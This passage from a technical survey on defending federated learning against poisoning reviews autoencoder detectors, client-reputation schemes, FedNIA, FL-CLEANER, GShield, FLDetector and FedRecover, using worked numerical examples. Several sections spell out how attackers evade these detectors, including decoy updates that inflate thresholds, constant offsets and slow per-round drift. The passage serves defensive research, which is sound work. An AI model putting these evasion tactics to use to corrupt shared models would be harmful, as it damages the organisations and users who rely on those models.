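Li and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling may not give the best short description of an update, but it is fast. The encoder and decoder of their autoencoder each had two hidden layers of 500 units, and the encoder compressed its input to 100 numbers.

They showed that, for a linear model, the expected damage in one step is proportional to the attackers' share of the total weight and grows with how much the attackers change their updates. They argued that attackers therefore have to make large changes to do much harm, and that large changes are likely to stand out. But this analysis covers only one step, and the Trim attack does its damage over many rounds.

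The experiments used MNIST, FEMNIST and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets that the model had to classify as positive or negative. The data were non-IID. On MNIST, for example, most clients had images of only two digits. In the untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 of the 100 clients in each round were malicious and either reversed the signs of their updates or added random noise. In the backdoor tests, 20 or 30 clients tried to make the model classify a 7 as a 5, or any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive.

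The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that are flagged. A score of 1 means perfect detection.

| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed signs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The global model was also more accurate than it was with Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) in every test of an untargeted attack.

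These results come from favourable conditions. The public dataset was the test portion of each benchmark, so it came from the same source as the clients' data. The untargeted attacks were also crude. Li and colleagues did not test the Krum attack, the Trim attack or the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, all from 2019.

Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) point out in *FL-CLEANER* that setting the threshold at the average excludes about half of the clients even when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to accuracy in their tests. However, removing clients does more harm when few others have similar data.

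They also argued that attackers cannot know the threshold in advance, because it depends on all the updates in the round. But an attacker can still raise it. If 70 honest clients have an error of 1 and 30 malicious ones have an error of 5, the average is 2.2, and the server removes all 30. If one of the attackers instead sends an update with an error of 1,000, the average rises to 12.15, and the server removes only that client and keeps the other 29 attackers.

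### Keeping a record of each client

The autoencoder evaluates each update separately, but a server can also learn which clients tend to send bad ones. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging, which estimates the quality of each client's updates with a hidden Markov model. Such a model uses a series of observations to infer a state that cannot be observed directly and may change over time. Once a client has sent enough bad updates, the server blocks it from later rounds. On four datasets, the method was more robust than earlier rules to both faulty and malicious clients.

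An attacker can exploit such a record by behaving well at first. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, made this criticism of Adaptive Federated Averaging and proposed a rule that also considers recent behaviour. If the server has judged B of a client's updates honest and M malicious, it draws the probability of selecting that client from the distribution Beta(1 + B, 1 + M), which has the mean

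(1 + B) / (2 + B + M)

Suppose a client sends 50 good updates and then ten bad ones. Its full record gives a mean of 51/62, or 0.82, so the server would keep selecting it. Wan and colleagues also count good and bad updates over just the last ten rounds in which the client took part, and use whichever record has the lower share of good updates. The recent record gives a mean of 1/12, or 0.08.

Both methods depend on some other test to decide which updates were bad. If an attack passes that test, the attacker's record improves with every round. *BayBFed* (2023), a Bayesian defence against backdoors, instead applies a probabilistic model to the updates themselves.

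### How crafted updates passed the autoencoder

Autoencoder detection suffered its first serious setback in *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a rival method of the same name. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested the variational autoencoder of Li and colleagues on 300 FEMNIST writers, 84 of them malicious. They gave it a clean dataset made up of all the clients' training data, which no real server would have.

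Each table cell gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate. The untargeted attack is the one that Fang and colleagues designed.

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.99 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.37 | 0.71 / 0.35 |
| Scaling | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.42 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.71 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.68 |
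| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.11 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 |

Under the untargeted attack with FedAvg, the detector missed 99% of the malicious clients. It classified 71% of all clients correctly, while flagging nobody would have been correct for the 72% who were honest.

Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the detector's central assumption, that malicious updates differ statistically from honest ones. An attacker can craft an update that moves the global model in a harmful direction without looking unusual. In the two-parameter example, the attacker is the client that sends (1, 2) when the others send (3, 6). If 84 clients do something similar in every round, the effect builds up even though no single update looks abnormal. Better clean data would not help, because the detector's model of normal updates is already accurate.

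This cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector with FedAvg missed 99% of malicious clients in the scaling attack, even though they multiplied their updates by 100. A simpler test that used only the length of each update missed 29%. The threshold may be partly responsible. Under the untargeted attack with FedAvg, the detector flagged only about five of the 300 clients. If the server used the average error as its threshold, a few extreme errors could have raised the threshold above nearly all the other clients' errors.

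The detector did best against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, even though that attack keeps every parameter within the normal spread. This is probably because the attack limits each parameter separately, so the combination of parameters can still be unusual, which an autoencoder can detect. With Krum, however, the detector also flagged 71% of the honest clients.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FLDetector did better than the autoencoder in most cases and about equally well in the others.

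Wan and colleagues later used an autoencoder only to repair updates that remain after the server has removed suspicious ones by other means. The server trains the autoencoder on past updates that it judged reliable, divides the remaining current updates into two groups by reconstruction error, and replaces each update in the high-error group with its reconstruction. In the two-parameter example, it would replace (4, 2) with (1.6, 3.2), which follows the pattern of honest updates.

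They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 15 of 50 clients malicious. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the global model reached 73.4% accuracy with the repair step and 71.4% without it, compared with 75.5% for FedAvg with no attack. Under three other attacks, repair added 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Most of the protection therefore came from the other filters.

### Comparing what the models do with an input

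Models with quite different parameters can behave alike, and a small change to a few parameters can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Some recent defences therefore compare activations, the values that a network's neurons produce for a given input.

*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses random noise as the input, so the server needs no data. In each round, the server runs 100 noise inputs through the current global model and averages each neuron's activation. It trains an autoencoder to rebuild these averages, then runs the same noise through each client's model and measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the result.

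They justify this with an approximation. If a client changes the parameters by a small amount Δ, the average activations change by about JΔ, where J contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each parameter. The squared size of the change is

‖JΔ‖² = ΔᵀJᵀJΔ

A parameter therefore counts more if it has a larger effect on the activations. But the inputs are noise, and the parameter's effect may differ on real images or on images with a backdoor trigger.

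FedNIA relies on the global model and an honest majority of clients instead of a clean dataset, so the server does not have to collect data. However, it makes a stronger assumption about clients than FLTrust does, because FLTrust can work when most clients are malicious.

FedNIA removes a client if its error is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Hallaji and colleagues support this choice with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that in any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + λ²) can be λ or more standard deviations above the mean. For λ = 2, the limit is one fifth, so the server can never remove more than a fifth of the clients in a round, however many are malicious.

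The experiments went up to this limit, with 10 malicious clients out of 50. At most nine clients can then exceed the threshold. If all 10 attackers have the same large error and the honest clients all have the same small error, the threshold equals the attackers' error, so the server removes no clients.

FedNIA nevertheless ranked first for every type of attack on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Hallaji and colleagues report that its accuracy remained fairly stable as the share of attackers rose from 2% to 20%. The server may have caught some attackers because their errors varied enough, and the rest may have done limited damage because these tests used only data poisoning. In a further test, adaptive attackers did not know what defence the server used. Hallaji and colleagues say that more advanced adaptive attacks and very unbalanced data may cause problems for the method.

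FL-CLEANER also compares activations but keeps a small clean dataset of 250 labelled images. The server trains a copy of the initial global model on these images. After ten warm-up passes, it records the model's activations over ten more. It subtracts their geometric median from the activations and trains a variational autoencoder on the differences, with each image's label as an extra input. In every round, the server runs the same images through the clients' models, subtracts the geometric median of the clients' activations, and uses the autoencoder to calculate a reconstruction error for each client.

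This requires far less clean data than the 10,000 images that Ben Ghali and colleagues gave FedCVAE, an earlier autoencoder defence, in their comparison. The server still has to obtain the images, though, and FL-CLEANER adds the assumption that most clients are honest, because the geometric median is reliable only if they are.

The server sorts clients by error and looks for a gap, so that it doesn't remove half of them when nobody attacks. It accepts clients in order, starting with the lowest error, until the next client's error is higher than the last by more than 30% of the whole range of errors. It then removes every client above the gap.

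In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, this rule caught every attacker in four untargeted attacks and removed no honest clients. With no attackers, it removed less than 1% of clients. The attackers reversed the signs of their updates, added noise, sent constant values or sent updates ten times the normal length. None of these was a crafted attack of the sort that defeated the autoencoder in 2022.

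Like the average, the gap rule is vulnerable to a decoy. Suppose honest clients have errors of 0.001 to 0.003 and attackers 0.05. The range is 0.049, so the server stops at any gap larger than about 0.015 and removes all the attackers. If one attacker sends an update with an error of 0.4, the permitted gap grows to 0.12. The server now accepts the other attackers and removes only the decoy. FL-CLEANER limits how large a decoy's error can be, because it compresses the activations to between 0 and 1 before measuring errors.

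Ben Ghali and colleagues also tested two backdoor attacks on each dataset, and with FL-CLEANER the backdoors worked on at most 0.3% of images. But in two of the four cases, the backdoor worked on less than 10% of images even without a defence, so there was little to prevent. They conclude that FL-CLEANER is the only effective defence that does not reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector gave higher accuracy under both attacks (75.0% and 71.4%, compared with 67.2% and 69.1% for FL-CLEANER), although it left the backdoors working on 16% and 44% of images.

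### Learning the baseline from early rounds

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, returned to the idea of learning from the clients' own updates. Their server treats the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds as safe, meaning that it assumes no attackers are present. In each safe round, it takes the last layer of every update, calculates the cosine similarities between clients, and divides the clients into two clusters. It treats the main cluster as normal and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores. At the end, it averages these figures to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In later rounds, it accepts client i if

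|sim_i − μ| / σ ≤ z

where sim_i is the client's similarity score and z is a fixed threshold.

The experiments used 50 clients with non-IID data, and 25 took part in each round. Malicious clients, between 5% and 25% of the total, relabelled one class as another. The main measure was recall on the relabelled class, the share of its examples that the global model still classified correctly.

On CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of network traffic, GShield kept this recall at 77% with five safe rounds and 25% of clients malicious. With the four other defences tested, it was below 0.3%. The difference was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where GShield reached 92% and the best alternative, the trimmed mean, reached 89%. More safe rounds did not always help, as recall on the network data under the same attack fell to 62% with 15.

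Sameera K. M. and colleagues say that GShield needs no clean auxiliary data, but the updates from the safe rounds serve the same purpose. Whether assuming clean early rounds is weaker than assuming clean data depends on the application. Hospitals that know one another could reasonably begin with trusted members only, but an attacker can register fake devices with a public phone app on the first day, and the server cannot check that the early rounds were clean. In the experiments, malicious clients joined only after the safe rounds had ended, so the results do not show what happens when attackers take part in those rounds.

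### When an attacker is present from the start

A simplified version of GShield's test shows how contamination would affect it. Suppose honest similarity scores are normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, while malicious scores have mean 0.2 and the same standard deviation. The server accepts scores within two standard deviations of its baseline mean. With a clean baseline, it accepts scores between 0.4 and 0.8, which lets through only about 2% of malicious updates.

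If a fraction p of the baseline updates are malicious, the mean and variance become

μ = 0.6 − 0.4p

σ² = 0.01 + 0.16·p(1 − p)

The mean moves towards the attackers, but the increase in variance matters more.

| Malicious share of the baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score accepted | Malicious updates accepted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 13% |
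| 10% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 72% |

GShield's clustering step offers some protection because it can put clearly different updates into the smaller cluster before the server calculates the baseline. It helps less against attackers whose early updates are only slightly unusual, since those updates can end up in the main cluster and widen it.

Clustering could also weaken the defence. The pseudo-code selects the densest cluster, and attackers who send near-copies of one update would form a very dense one. If the server chose that cluster, it would treat the attackers' similarity scores as normal and reject honest clients for being too different from one another.

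An autoencoder can be even more sensitive to contamination. In the two-parameter example, suppose an attacker sends (4, −2) during training, an update at right angles to the honest line. With a code of one number, the autoencoder can represent only one direction. If honest updates are far more common, it learns their line and rebuilds the attack as (0, 0), with an error of 20.

An autoencoder with a two-number code can represent both directions, so the error for the attack falls to zero, however rare the attack was in training. A real autoencoder compresses millions of parameters and cannot represent everything, but a 100-number code may well have room for one repeated attack. The 2019 method of Li and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem because it learns from past client updates. Their 2020 method avoids it by generating the training examples on the server.

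Some methods keep updating the baseline during training, so they do not need a safe period at the start, but later attacks can affect the baseline. FedNIA learns its baseline from the latest global model in every round. Hallaji and colleagues argue that malicious updates do little harm to this baseline, because the server filters most of them out and the honest majority outweighs the rest. This is plausible for the data poisoning they tested, since those clients trained normally on corrupted data. It does not hold for model poisoning, because FedNIA combines the accepted updates with FedAvg, and one greatly enlarged update that passes the filter can outweigh all the others. In the next round, the server would train its autoencoder on the poisoned model and measure honest clients against it.

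## 2022: Predicting each client's next update from its past

FLDetector, designed by Zhang and colleagues, checks each client's update against that client's own past updates, whereas an autoencoder compares it with updates from any client. An honest client's data stay the same from one round to the next, so its updates should change only because the global model has changed, and the server can calculate that change exactly. FLDetector needs neither a clean dataset nor a period without attackers.

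Kardam, a 2018 method for asynchronous training, used a cruder form of the same check. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the server records how fast each client's gradient changes as the model changes, and filters out gradients with an unusual rate. The rate does not depend on direction, so a client that always reverses its gradient has the same rate as an honest one. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 test with three Byzantine clients in which Kardam filtered out about as large a share of the honest gradients as of the malicious ones. FLDetector predicts the direction of the change as well as its size.

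### How an honest client's gradient changes

In FLDetector, a client update is a gradient, which the server subtracts from the global model. If client i computes its gradient on all its data, its updates in two successive rounds satisfy:

g_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + H_i·(w_t − w_(t−1))

Here w_t is the global model in round t and H_i is the client's integrated Hessian. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each part of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. These rates can vary between the old model and the new one, so the integrated Hessian averages them along the straight line between the two, which makes the equation exact for any smooth loss.

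Suppose the model has one parameter, w, and each client's loss is (w − a)², where a is the value that best fits that client's data. The gradient is 2(w − a) and the Hessian is always 2. If the global model moves from 3 to 2.5, every honest client's gradient should change by 2 × (−0.5) = −1.

| Client | First update | Second update | Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, a = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
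| Reverses its gradient, a = 1 | −4 | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| Trains faithfully on false data, a = 10 | −14 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Same false data, update multiplied by 100 | −1,400 | −1,500 | −1,401 | 99 |

FLDetector can catch the client that reverses its gradient because its update rises by 1 when it should fall by 1. It misses the client with false data, which sends exactly the update the server predicts. FLDetector therefore checks whether a client followed the training procedure, which a client can do even on bad data. Zhang and colleagues likewise define a malicious client as one whose update differs from the true gradient on its own data, a definition that excludes most data poisoning.

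Scaling exposes the client with false data because it also multiplies the change between rounds. If a client multiplies its true gradient by s, its distance from the prediction is

|s − 1| · ‖H_i·(w_t − w_(t−1))‖

This matters for backdoors, which usually depend on scaling. Without scaling, the attacker has only the influence its data give it, though that can still be considerable. With FedAvg and four honest clients at a = 1, one client at a = 10 moves the final model from 1 to 2.8, and one at a = 100 moves it to 20.8. In both cases, the client's updates match the prediction exactly.

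An attacker can get the same result without false data by adding a fixed vector c to its honest gradient in every round. The prediction starts from the client's last update, which already contains c, so c cancels out when the server compares the new update with the prediction. In the example, the client with a = 10 is the same as an honest client that adds −18 each time. The update jumps relative to the prediction only in the round when c is first added, so a server that begins checking later will not detect the attack. Zhang and colleagues say that a malicious client's update will differ from the prediction no matter how accurate the Hessian is, but this attack is an exception that they did not test.

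### Estimating the Hessian

The server cannot calculate the Hessian H_i, because that requires the client's data. H_i would also be too large to store, since a model with 100,000 parameters has a Hessian with 10 billion entries. But the prediction only needs the product of H_i and the latest change in the model, which FLDetector estimates with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm from numerical optimisation.

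The server stores the changes in the global model over the last N rounds and the corresponding changes in the global update. Each pair shows how the gradient changed when the model moved in one direction. With one parameter, the Hessian estimate is a slope. If the global gradient fell from 3 to 2 while the model moved from 3.5 to 3, the Hessian is about 1/0.5 = 2. In a large model, ten rounds provide information on at most ten directions, and L-BFGS assumes the same curvature in all the others.

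FLDetector uses one estimate for all the clients. Zhang and colleagues say this is for efficiency, because the server then stores only N pairs of changes and the computation in each round grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters. A shared estimate works when the clients' losses have similar curvature, as in the example, where the Hessian is 2 for every value of a.

Detection also requires the clients to share one Hessian. If the server estimated a separate Hessian from each client's own updates, the client that reverses its gradient would get a Hessian of −2. The server would then predict −4 + (−2) × (−0.5) = −3, which is what the client sends. The client that scales its gradient would get a Hessian of 200, and its update would match the server's prediction too.

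Attackers can still distort the shared estimate through the global update. Suppose 28 of 100 clients use the false data and multiply their updates by 100, and the server averages all the updates. The estimated Hessian rises from 2 to about 57. An honest client's update is then 27.7 away from its prediction and an attacker's is 71.3 away, compared with 0 and 99 if the estimate were correct, so the attackers still stand out, but much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why FLDetector was more accurate with Krum, the trimmed mean or the median than with FedAvg.

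### From distances to a list of malicious clients

In each round, the server measures the distance between each client's update and the update it predicted for that client, then normalizes each distance by dividing it by the sum of all clients' distances. This makes rounds comparable, because the distances tend to shrink as the model changes less. A client's suspicion score is the average of its normalized distance over the last N rounds.

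For example, suppose four honest clients have a = 1, a fifth client, the attacker, reverses its gradient, and the server uses FedAvg. The reversed gradient lowers the estimated Hessian to 1.2, so the predicted change is −0.6. Each honest client is 0.4 away from its prediction and the attacker is 1.6 away, so each honest client's share of the total distance is 0.125 and the attacker's is 0.5.

The server then decides whether the scores show an attack. It uses k-means, an algorithm that divides numbers into k groups around k centres, and the gap statistic, which is used to estimate how many groups there are. The procedure has four steps.

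1. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, divides them into k groups for each k from 1 to 10, and measures how tightly the groups fit.
2. It does the same with 20 sets of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. It chooses the smallest k for which one more group would bring no clear improvement over the random sets. If k is 1, it assumes that there is no attack.
4. If k is more than 1, it divides the clients into two groups and classifies everyone in the group with the higher average score as malicious.

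After a detection, the server removes these clients and restarts training from the beginning. FLDetector does not need to know the number of attackers.

The published algorithm stops after its first detection, so a decoy could work here as it does against the autoencoder thresholds. If k-means put one very inconsistent decoy client in a group of its own, the other attackers would remain after the restart unless the server ran the detector again.

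### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 100 clients and q = 0.5, and FEMNIST with 300 writers. They made 28% of the clients malicious, which let them divide the attackers into four equal groups for the distributed backdoor. All clients took part in every round. The window N was ten rounds, and detection began in round 50, because updates were unstable in the first few dozen rounds.

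On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every attacker in all 16 combinations of four attacks and four aggregation rules. Its false positive rate ranged from 0 to 0.20. It was highest for the scaling attack with FedAvg, where the server removed about 43 of the 216 honest clients. FLDetector did worse on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table below gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
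|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Scaling | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.15 |

With the median as the aggregation rule, the untargeted attack cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, while accuracy with FLDetector was 65.9%. On FEMNIST, the same attack reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 14.3%, and FLDetector restored it to 63.2%. On these two datasets, the three backdoors worked on 53% to 95% of triggered images without the detector and on at most 2.4% with it.

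FLDetector is not enough on its own if it misses a few attackers. On MNIST with FedAvg, it missed three of the 28 attackers (11%) in the scaling attack, and the backdoor still worked on 99.6% of triggered images. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a robust aggregation rule, which can withstand the few attackers that remain.

They also tested a version without the Hessian, which predicts that each client will send the same update as last time. In the one-parameter example, this version cannot distinguish the honest client, whose update goes from 4 to 3, from the client whose update goes from −4 to −3. A client that sends the same malicious update every round would look more consistent than an honest one. On FEMNIST with the median, this version missed 86% of the attackers who used *A Little Is Enough* and flagged 69% of honest clients, which is worse than guessing.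 On CIFAR-10, however, it did about as well as FLDetector against the scaling attack and the distributed backdoor. Checking only the length of each update also worked well against scaling on that dataset. The Hessian therefore helps most against attacks that do not simply enlarge the update.

### Why different data cause errors

Detection became less accurate once the clients' data differed beyond a threshold that depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, detection accuracy also began to fall when more than 30 of 100 clients were attackers for the untargeted attack, and more than 20 for *A Little Is Enough*. The final model was still at least about as accurate as without the detector.

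The shared Hessian probably explains part of the problem with non-IID data. Suppose an honest client's loss is 3(w − 1)², which is three times as curved as the others'. As the model moves from 3 to 2.5, the client's gradient falls from 12 to 9. With a shared Hessian of 2, the server predicts 11, an error of 2, which is the same as for the attacker who reverses its gradient. Clients that train on a different random batch each round add further error, because their gradients would change even if the model did not. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector could not identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributes such failures to non-IID data.

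### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that an honest client has a lower expected score than a malicious one. It applies when the clients' data are IID, the server uses FedAvg, and the attackers reverse their true gradients in every round. The gradients must also be smooth with some constant L, and the learning rate must be below 1/((N + 2)L). The theorem covers none of the four attacks in the main experiments. A lower expected score also does not guarantee that k-means will group the clients correctly.

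The published proof actually deals with a different attacker. Writing ∇f for the client's true gradient, Ĥ for the estimated Hessian and Δw for the change in the model, it gives the malicious client's distance as

‖∇f(w_(t−1)) + ∇f(w_t) + Ĥ·Δw‖

This is correct for a client that was honest in the previous round and reverses its gradient in the current one. In the example, such a client sends 4 and then −3. The server predicts 3, so the distance is 6. A client that reverses its gradient every round is only 2 away from its prediction, and the proof does not cover this case.

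Comparing the two distances directly shows when a reversing client is farther from its predicted update than an honest one. If H is the client's true integrated Hessian, the honest client's distance is ‖Ĥ·Δw − H·Δw‖ and the reversing client's is ‖Ĥ·Δw + H·Δw‖. The reversing client's distance is larger exactly when the predicted change and the true change are less than 90 degrees apart. Even a rough estimate of the Hessian can satisfy this condition, so the method is more plausible than its faulty proof makes it seem.

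The comparison also shows that the theorem needs to limit the number of attackers, but it doesn't. If three of the five clients in the example reverse their gradients, the average gradient has the wrong sign and its slope is −0.4. The server then predicts a change of +0.2. Honest clients differ from the server's predictions by 1.2 and attackers by 0.8, so the honest clients look more suspicious. With FedAvg, FLDetector therefore needs most clients to be honest, at least against this attack.

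### The authors' own adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack on FLDetector. A malicious client chooses its update g to minimise

λ · (attack loss) + (1 − λ) · ‖g − prediction‖

The attack loss is the objective of an existing attack, and the client estimates the server's prediction using a Hessian calculated from its own data. A smaller λ keeps the update closer to the prediction and makes it less harmful.

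They tested the scaling attack adapted in this way on CIFAR-10, with median aggregation and λ from 0.2 to 1. Detection became less accurate as λ fell, but the backdoor success rate stayed low because updates close to the prediction did little damage. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack, one dataset and one aggregation rule.

The formula also treats each round separately, whereas an attacker can plan over many. Each prediction starts from the client's last update, including any error the client introduced. In the one-parameter example, a client could move 0.1 away from its prediction in every round. After 100 rounds, its update would be about 10 away from its honest gradient, but its distance from the prediction would still be 0.1 in each round. If random batches cause larger errors among honest clients, the attacker will not stand out. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan,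 Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that evaded FLDetector by adding a small deviation to the prediction in each round.

### Other ways to predict an update

Later methods use different predictions. FLANDERS, from *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), forecasts the clients' models instead of their gradients. It arranges the models from round t in a matrix Θ_t, with one column for each client, and assumes that

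Θ_t = A·Θ_(t−1)·B + noise

The server estimates the matrices A and B from earlier rounds. A combines values from different parameters and B combines values from different clients, so each client's forecast also depends on the other clients. This can capture regular patterns that a shared Hessian would miss, but it lets malicious clients influence the forecasts for honest ones.

*STAR-FL* (2026) uses a simpler prediction, an average of the client's past updates that gives more weight to recent ones. The server compares the directions of this average and the new update, groups the clients by similarity, and flags the smaller group. In its tests, the attackers inserted a backdoor trigger into their training examples only in every third round, so their behaviour changed repeatedly. A client that attacks the same way every time would be more consistent. The comparison also ignores the length of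 the updates, so this part of the defence cannot detect whether a client has scaled its update.

All these methods need a recent record of each client. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) includes a theorem that detectors of this kind become unreliable when clients take part too rarely.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) returns to the L-BFGS prediction and groups clients by their scores over a sliding window of rounds. It excludes the clients it detects and marks the whole window as compromised, because their updates have already affected the model. FLDetector deals with this damage by restarting, so honest clients repeat little work if detection comes at round 60 but almost all of it if detection comes at round 1,900.

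### Rebuilding a poisoned model from stored updates

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used the same mathematics to reduce the work clients must do in retraining. The server stores every global model and every client update during the original training. Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server removes them, returns to the initial model and trains again. In most rounds, it estimates each remaining client's update instead of having the client compute it.

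FLDetector compares a client's gradients in two successive rounds. FedRecover compares its gradients at two models from the same round, one from the original training and one from the recovery:

estimated update = stored update + H_i·(recovered model − original model)

Suppose a client has the loss (w − 1)². In round 40 of the original training, the poisoned model was at 5 and the client sent a gradient of 8. In round 40 of the recovery, the model is at 2. The server estimates 8 + 2 × (2 − 5) = 2, which is exactly the gradient the client would have calculated.

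FedRecover needs a separate Hessian for each client. Cao and colleagues found that with FLDetector's shared Hessian, the recovered model could be little better than random guessing. A detector can tolerate some error in its predictions because it only has to separate honest from malicious clients, but FedRecover replaces the clients' updates with its estimates, and the errors accumulate. A separate Hessian would let an attacker send updates that match the server's predictions for it, but FedRecover relies on another method to find the attackers before recovery begins.

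To limit the errors, the server asks clients for exact updates in four situations:

- in the first 20 rounds, which provide the first data for L-BFGS;
- in every tenth round after that;
- whenever an estimated update contains an unusually large value, in which case only that client has to respond;
- in the last five rounds.

Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests add up to 222 exact updates per client, a saving of about 89% compared with full retraining.

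The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, a set of shopping records and the smartphone movement data. In one MNIST test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked on every triggered image, even though the server combined updates with the trimmed mean. Full retraining and FedRecover both reduced the attack success rate to 0.01, with a testing error of 0.07, and FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work of retraining. After the Trim attack, FedRecover saved less work when the clients' data differed more, because more of its estimates contained unusually large values.

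The server needed both the estimates and the corrections to recover an accurate model. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the model recovered after the Trim attack had an error of 0.07. The error rose to 0.61 when the server used only the exact updates and skipped the rounds in between, to 0.37 without the regular corrections, and to 0.26 without the check for large values. When the server replayed the stored updates without adjusting them, the model performed close to random guessing.

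Cao and colleagues also compared FedRecover with fine-tuning, in which the server trains the poisoned model further on clean data it holds. On MNIST, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, ten times as many as FLTrust uses by default. It did much worse when the mix of classes in the clean data differed from the mix in the clients' data.

Cao and colleagues' theorem bounds the distance between the recovered model and the one that full retraining would produce. It assumes a strongly convex loss, FedAvg, a small enough learning rate, an error of at most M in every estimated update, and the detection of every malicious client. For a small learning rate, the bound approaches roughly 2M/μ as training continues, where μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. They also say that the distance falls exponentially as the clients do more work, but they derive this from the case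 M = 0, where the estimates are perfect and exact updates from clients bring no benefit. The theorem therefore does not explain how often the server should ask for exact updates.

### How recovery depends on detection

FedRecover removes only the influence of the clients that the detector flags. If the detector misses an attacker, the server keeps that client's stored updates and uses them to estimate new ones. The attacker can also send fresh malicious updates whenever the server asks for exact ones.

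Cao and colleagues varied the detector's false negative and false positive rates from 0 to 0.5 after the Trim attack. FedRecover's error stayed close to that of full retraining, except with FedAvg when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. But full retraining included the same missed attackers, so the result shows only that FedRecover itself adds little error. The trimmed mean discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each parameter, which is ample protection against the ten that remain when the detector misses half of the 20 attackers.

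In a further test, the attackers that detection had missed enlarged their backdoor updates to make up for those the server had removed, but the backdoor success rate stayed low with the trimmed mean. Cao and colleagues left an attack on the whole sequence of training, detection and recovery for future work. Khan and colleagues later found that detection errors caused by their attack on FLDetector also made recovery less accurate.

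When the server uses FLDetector to list the malicious clients, the list can omit those that train faithfully on false data. In the one-parameter example with four honest clients at a = 1 and one at a = 10, FLDetector flags none of them. FedRecover would then keep all five and accurately reproduce the poisoned model, with its parameter at 2.8 instead of 1.

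## 2022 to 2026: Correcting or replacing the server's clean dataset

A client can follow the training procedure faithfully on false data, so the server also needs some way to judge the data. FLTrust does this with a root dataset, but in the original paper's tests it failed when too many of the root examples came from one class. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume a representative root dataset. The server does not know what distribution its examples should match.

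Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, point out that when clients hold very different data, each client's data also differs from the overall distribution. An honest client's update can therefore differ from the server's reference even if the server's sample is perfectly representative.

Some researchers responded by keeping the root dataset but changing how the server treats clients whose updates are inconsistent with it. Others had the server generate its own data from the client updates or the global model.

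### Pulling updates towards the reference

FLTrust lowers a client's weight when its update differs in direction from the server's. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BR-DRAG, which changes the client's update itself. Each round of BR-DRAG has four steps.

1. The server trains the global model on its root dataset for as many steps as the clients take. The resulting change is the reference update r, as in FLTrust.
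2. It measures how far each client's update g_i diverges from the reference: λ_i = c·(1 − cos(g_i, r)).
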